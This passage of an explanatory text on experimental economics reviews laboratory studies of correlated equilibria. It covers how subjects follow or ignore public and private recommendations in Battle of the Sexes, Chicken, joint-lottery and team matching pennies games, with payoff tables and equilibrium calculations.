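Duffy and colleagues recruited 214 students in Hong Kong to play 60 rounds of Battle of the Sexes. When two partners' choices matched, one earned 9 and the other 3; when they didn't, both earned 0. Before each round, a computer showed some pairs "X" or "Y" with equal probability, and both partners knew they had seen the same letter. Other pairs saw "@" or "#", and the rest saw nothing. Some subjects played with a random partner from their group of six each round, while others kept the same partner throughout.

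The mixed equilibrium predicts matches 37.5% of the time and average earnings of 2.25, compared with 100% and 6 if everyone follows the announcement.

| Partners and signal | Matches, all rounds | Earnings, all rounds | Matches, last ten rounds | Earnings, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changing partners, letters** | 91% | 5.47 | 99% | 5.96 |
| **Changing partners, symbols** | 58% | 3.48 | 67% | 4.04 |
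| **Changing partners, no signal** | 55% | 3.29 | 60% | 3.58 |
| **Same partner, letters** | 86% | 5.14 | 88% | 5.27 |
| **Same partner, symbols** | 92% | 5.49 | 100% | 6.00 |
| **Same partner, no signal** | 87% | 5.21 | 80% | 4.80 |

With changing partners, subjects used the letters to get almost all of the possible gain. By the last ten rounds, nearly every pair matched by choosing the letter they had seen.

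Subjects who saw symbols had to settle on a shared meaning for them, and five of the nine groups with changing partners did so. "@" came to mean X in three of those groups and Y in the other two. The remaining four groups never agreed on a meaning. In one of these, players who preferred X chose it 77% of the time, and players who preferred Y chose X 26% of the time. These rates almost exactly matched the mixed equilibrium, and the group's players earned 2.20 on average. Across all nine groups, the symbols produced no significant improvement over having no signal.

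Subjects who changed partners and saw no signal still matched their partner's choice more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. In four of the nine groups, both players tended to choose X. In one group, both chose X in 84% of pairings, so the players who preferred Y usually accepted the smaller share.

For subjects who kept the same partner, a signal made no significant difference, because most pairs found another way to coordinate. Seven of the nine pairs without a signal divided their matches about evenly between X and Y, usually by switching every round. Two of these pairs matched in all 60 rounds, and another switched only once, about halfway through. Two of the eight pairs who saw symbols ignored them and took turns instead. Strict alternation avoids the risk that a run of coin tosses will favour one player.

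A player with a fixed partner can also keep refusing to give way to them. One pair who saw letters ignored them and matched only on Y, then failed to match in any of the last ten rounds. That pair accounts for nearly all of the shortfall from 100% in the table.

People may be less willing to accept a coin toss when more depends on it. Forges and Ray describe a 2018 experiment by Anbarci, Feltovich and Gurdal that used several versions of Battle of the Sexes. Subjects were less likely to follow a public recommendation when the two players' shares were more unequal, and when they had less to lose by ignoring it.

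### Private recommendations in Chicken

Experimenters use Chicken, the economists' name for games with the structure of Aumann's crossing example, to test whether private recommendations can do better than a public coin.

In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) paid 48 to a player who insisted while the other yielded, and 9 to the one who yielded. Both received 39 if both yielded and 3 if both insisted. A mediator told exactly one player to insist in 75% of cases and both to yield in the other 25%. Players who always obey average 31.1 each, compared with 21 in the mixed equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) report in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* that subjects followed roughly 80% of the recommendations and earned well above the mixed equilibrium, but less than they would have earned by always obeying. Duffy and Feltovich put the mixed equilibrium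 at 20.4, but these payoffs give 21. If each player obeyed 80% of the time, independently of the other, the average would be about 28.

Duffy and Feltovich's own experiment used smaller payoffs:

| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

In the mixed equilibrium each player insists with probability 2/5 and earns 5.4. The 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Pittsburgh, played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. They knew the probabilities behind the recommendations and that they were free to ignore them. Each subject saw one of four kinds:

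- Good recommendations told only player 1 to insist, only player 2 to insist, or both to yield, with equal probability.
- Nash recommendations always told exactly one player to insist, as a public coin would.
- Bad recommendations told exactly one player to insist in 80% of cases and both to insist in the other 20%.
- Very good recommendations told both to yield in 80% of cases and exactly one to insist in the other 20%.

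All the recommendations except the very good ones are correlated equilibria. Under the very good plan, a player told to yield knows there is an 8/9 chance that the other player was also told to yield. If the other player obeys, insisting earns an average of 8, compared with about 6.6 for yielding, so the player gains by disobeying.

| Recommendations | Followed | Followed by chance | Earnings if all obey | Actual earnings |
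|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 73% | 53% | 6.33 | 5.44 |
| **Nash** | 67% | 50% | 6.00 | 5.65 |
| **Bad** | 54% | 48% | 4.80 | 5.18 |
| **Very good** | 60% | 58% | 6.80 | 5.35 |

The "by chance" column shows how often players would comply by coincidence if they ignored the recommendations and played the mixed equilibrium. In the last five rounds, subjects followed 76% of the good recommendations, 53% of the bad and 51% of the very good. The bad plan is self-enforcing, though its payoffs are low. Forges and Ray cite the 76% and 53% rates but mistakenly describe the bad recommendations as coming from a plan that is not a correlated equilibrium.

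Without recommendations, subjects earned an average of 5.39, almost exactly the 5.4 expected in the mixed equilibrium. Both players insisted in 16% of games, one did in 50%, and neither did in 34%. The mixed equilibrium predicts 16%, 48% and 36%. It fits the averages better than the individual sessions, because some sessions drifted towards one of the pure equilibria. Even so, the two players' choices were broadly independent, and independent randomisation is a fair description of how strangers play this game.

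The good recommendations changed what people did but raised their earnings by only 0.06 over playing without recommendations, out of a possible 0.95. The gain was small because occasional disobedience lowers payoffs a lot when it makes both players insist. If each player obeys the good plan 73% of the time, independently of the other, the average payoff is 5.38, no better than with private randomisation. The Nash recommendations did somewhat better, gaining 0.26 out of a possible 0.61, though none of the differences in earnings between the four kinds of recommendation was statistically significant.

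Cason and Sharma's subjects gained more from the shared signal, partly because their game had more room for improvement. In its mixed equilibrium, both players insist 36% of the time, so a signal prevents many collisions even if players don't always follow it.

### Public and private signals with equal payoffs

In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, the good plan would also have paid more than the Nash plan, which makes it hard to tell whether people respond to the kind of signal or to its payoff. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, chose payoffs that remove this difference. If one player insisted and the other yielded, the one who insisted earned 17 and the one who yielded earned 11. Both earned 14 if both yielded and 2 if both insisted.

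One set of 48 subjects received a public signal that assigned exactly one player to insist. Another 48 received private recommendations, drawn from the same three equally likely combinations as the good plan. Each set played 20 rounds with changing partners. Players earn 14 if everyone follows either signal, and 13.25 in the mixed equilibrium.

| | Public signal | Private signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed "insist"** | 69% | 65% |
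| **Followed "yield"** | 88% | 75% |
| **Followed overall** | 78% | 72% |

The overall difference could be due to chance, but the difference for "yield" was statistically significant. The incentives explain the difference for "yield" well. A player who hears "yield" from the public signal knows that the other player will insist if he obeys, so disobeying lowers her payoff by 9. With the private signal, the other player is equally likely to have heard either word, so disobeying lowers her payoff by only 3 on average.

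Subjects with the private signal tended to follow "yield" more often than "insist", though the difference was only weakly significant. Incentives do not explain this difference, since disobeying either signal costs 3. Bone and colleagues suggest that some players prefer the equal split that results when both yield, or that yielding, which never earns a player less than 11, looks safer.

These seemingly kind departures can reduce the players' payoffs. The pair earns a total of 28 unless both insist, so the average payoff per player is 14 minus 12 times the probability that both insist. If players departed from the recommendations independently at the observed rates, they would average about 13.0 with the public signal and 12.5 with the private one. Both are below the mixed equilibrium's 13.25, so a signal that people follow three quarters of the time could leave them worse off than no signal.

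### Committing to a joint lottery

Letting a device choose for both players would stop them from disobeying its signals, but they have to agree to it first. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, tested whether players would agree, using a game very similar to Moulin and Vial's example, in which players who commit to the device can earn more than in the only correlated equilibrium.

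| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives each player a payoff of 3, so there is no mixed equilibrium to use as a baseline. A lottery over the three diagonal cells is a coarse correlated equilibrium with an average payoff of 10/3.

In the study's main test, 48 of its 264 subjects played 20 rounds with changing partners and decided each time whether to let the computer choose for them. Both players accepted in only 31 of 480 pairings, and both refused in 305. Acceptance fell over the rounds. The result was similar when partners stayed together and when the payoffs varied.

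Yet Forges and Ray report that when other subjects chose alone between 3 pounds for certain and a lottery over 2, 3 and 5 pounds, about 70% took the lottery. Dislike of risk therefore cannot be the main reason people refuse the lottery in the game. Georgalos and colleagues suggest that people dislike the unequal results, since in two of the three outcomes one player gets 5 pounds and the other gets 2. They also point out that refusing is the safer equilibrium.

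The second explanation needs no special tastes. Suppose player 2 accepts with probability p and otherwise plays Left. Player 1 then earns

(10/3)p + (5/3)(1 − p)

by accepting, because a player who accepts alone is equally likely to end up in any row against Left. Refusing and playing Top earns

(8/3)p + 3(1 − p).

Accepting earns more than refusing only if p is above 2/3. Individual subjects accepted about 22% of the time, and at that rate accepting would earn about 2.0 and refusing about 2.9. So a subject who wanted the lottery but had seen how others behaved was right to refuse it.

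### Talking before play

Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, let players create their own signal by talking, rather than giving them one from outside as in the experiments above. Their game was team matching pennies, with circles and squares in place of heads and tails. If all three players chose the same figure, the two teammates earned $7.50 each and the opponent nothing. Otherwise the opponent earned $15 and the teammates nothing.

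The 207 subjects each played once, in 69 groups of three. For 15 minutes beforehand, they could exchange anonymous typed messages with the whole group or privately with either of the other players. Nobody could make a binding promise.

| | Independent randomisation | Secret shared coin | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teammates choose the same figure** | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| **Teammates win** | 25% | 50% | 45% |
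| **Average earnings per teammate** | $1.88 | $3.75 | $3.37 |

Teammates matched in 59 of the 69 games, 33 times on circle and 26 times on square. They had thus coordinated their choices while remaining almost unpredictable to the opponent. Their choices had no detectable connection with the opponent's.

The transcripts show what went wrong in the other ten games. In four, a teammate proposed a last-minute change of figure, which left the other unsure what to do. In three, a player didn't choose the agreed figure. Only one failure seems to have come from a pair not seeing that they should match. In another 20 groups, whose members played three times with different partners, teammates failed to match twice in the 20 first games but only once in the 40 later ones. They won exactly half of those later games, as expected if teammates follow a shared coin.

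The combined data could also show correlated choices if different pairs had settled on different fixed plans. But the teammates never win in the game's pure equilibria, and Moreno and Wooders found that no mixture of Nash equilibria could explain the results, even allowing for mistakes. The experiment shows that pairs who can talk do much better than independent randomisation predicts, but it had no silent groups, so it did not measure how well the same people would have done without talking.

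### Why people obey or disobey

Subjects learned to ignore the very good recommendations, even though these offered the highest payoffs, which suggests that they did not follow recommendations only because an experimenter gave them. Georgalos and colleagues found something similar when their device made recommendations that subjects could disregard. Pairs played Top and Left in 145 of the 163 cases in which the device recommended it. When it recommended one of the other two diagonal cells, about two thirds of pairs still played Top and Left.

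Subjects may still follow signals partly out of deference to authority. Duffy and Feltovich accept that the word "recommendation" could have encouraged obedience. Duffy and colleagues avoided the word in Hong Kong, and subjects followed the letters almost perfectly, but the letters were also the names of the choices, which is a strong hint in itself.

Distrust of the other player has better experimental support. Cason and Sharma had some subjects play against robots that always followed recommendations, and these subjects carried out the plan. People might feel freer to exploit a robot or not want to share with one, so in another version other people received the robots' earnings. Subjects still carried out the plan, which suggests that doubt about what the other player would do mattered, rather than concern for what they would earn. Duffy and Feltovich, however, interpret the same study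 as evidence that doubt, social concern and error all play some part.

Doubt may also explain much of the difference between good and bad recommendations. In Duffy and Feltovich's game, insisting is the better choice only if the other player yields with probability above 0.6. Suppose everyone obeys with probability f. A player who hears "insist" from the good plan knows that the other has heard "yield", so obeying pays if f is above 0.6. With the bad plan, the other has also heard "insist" with probability 1/3, and therefore yields with probability

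(1 − f)/3 + 2f/3 = (1 + f)/3.

This is above 0.6 only if f is above 0.8. Subjects obeyed the good plan often enough to make obedience worthwhile, but fell far short of what the bad plan required. Consistent with this, following either kind of recommendation from the good plan raised their earnings on average, whereas following "insist" from the bad plan made no significant difference.

The bad plan also involves harder arithmetic. A referee suggested to Duffy and Feltovich that people may follow recommendations more readily when the probabilities they have to work out are 0, 1/2 or 1, as with the good and Nash plans, than when they are 1/3 and 2/3. The experiment cannot separate this possible effect from the effects of the bad plan's lower payoffs or its greater need for trust. But difficulty with conditional probabilities cannot fully explain disobedience. Subjects also ignored a third of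 the Nash recommendations and more than a fifth of Bone and colleagues' public ones, although both kinds reveal exactly what the other player has been told and so require no such calculation.

The temptation to depart from the signal also differs between games. In Battle of the Sexes, if one player departs from it, both get nothing. In Chicken, a player told to insist may bring about the fairest outcome in the table by yielding, and a player told to yield may get the largest payoff by insisting.

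Someone can also follow a signal without understanding why it helps. Duffy and Feltovich found that subjects were more likely to follow recommendations the more often doing so had worked for them, though past success explained only a little of their behaviour. People who repeat what has worked could therefore learn to follow good recommendations and ignore very good ones without comparing expected payoffs. The Hong Kong groups that gave "@" a meaning could have found it the same way. A stricter test of understanding is to have people design recommendations for robot players that obey only when obeying maximises their expected payoff.
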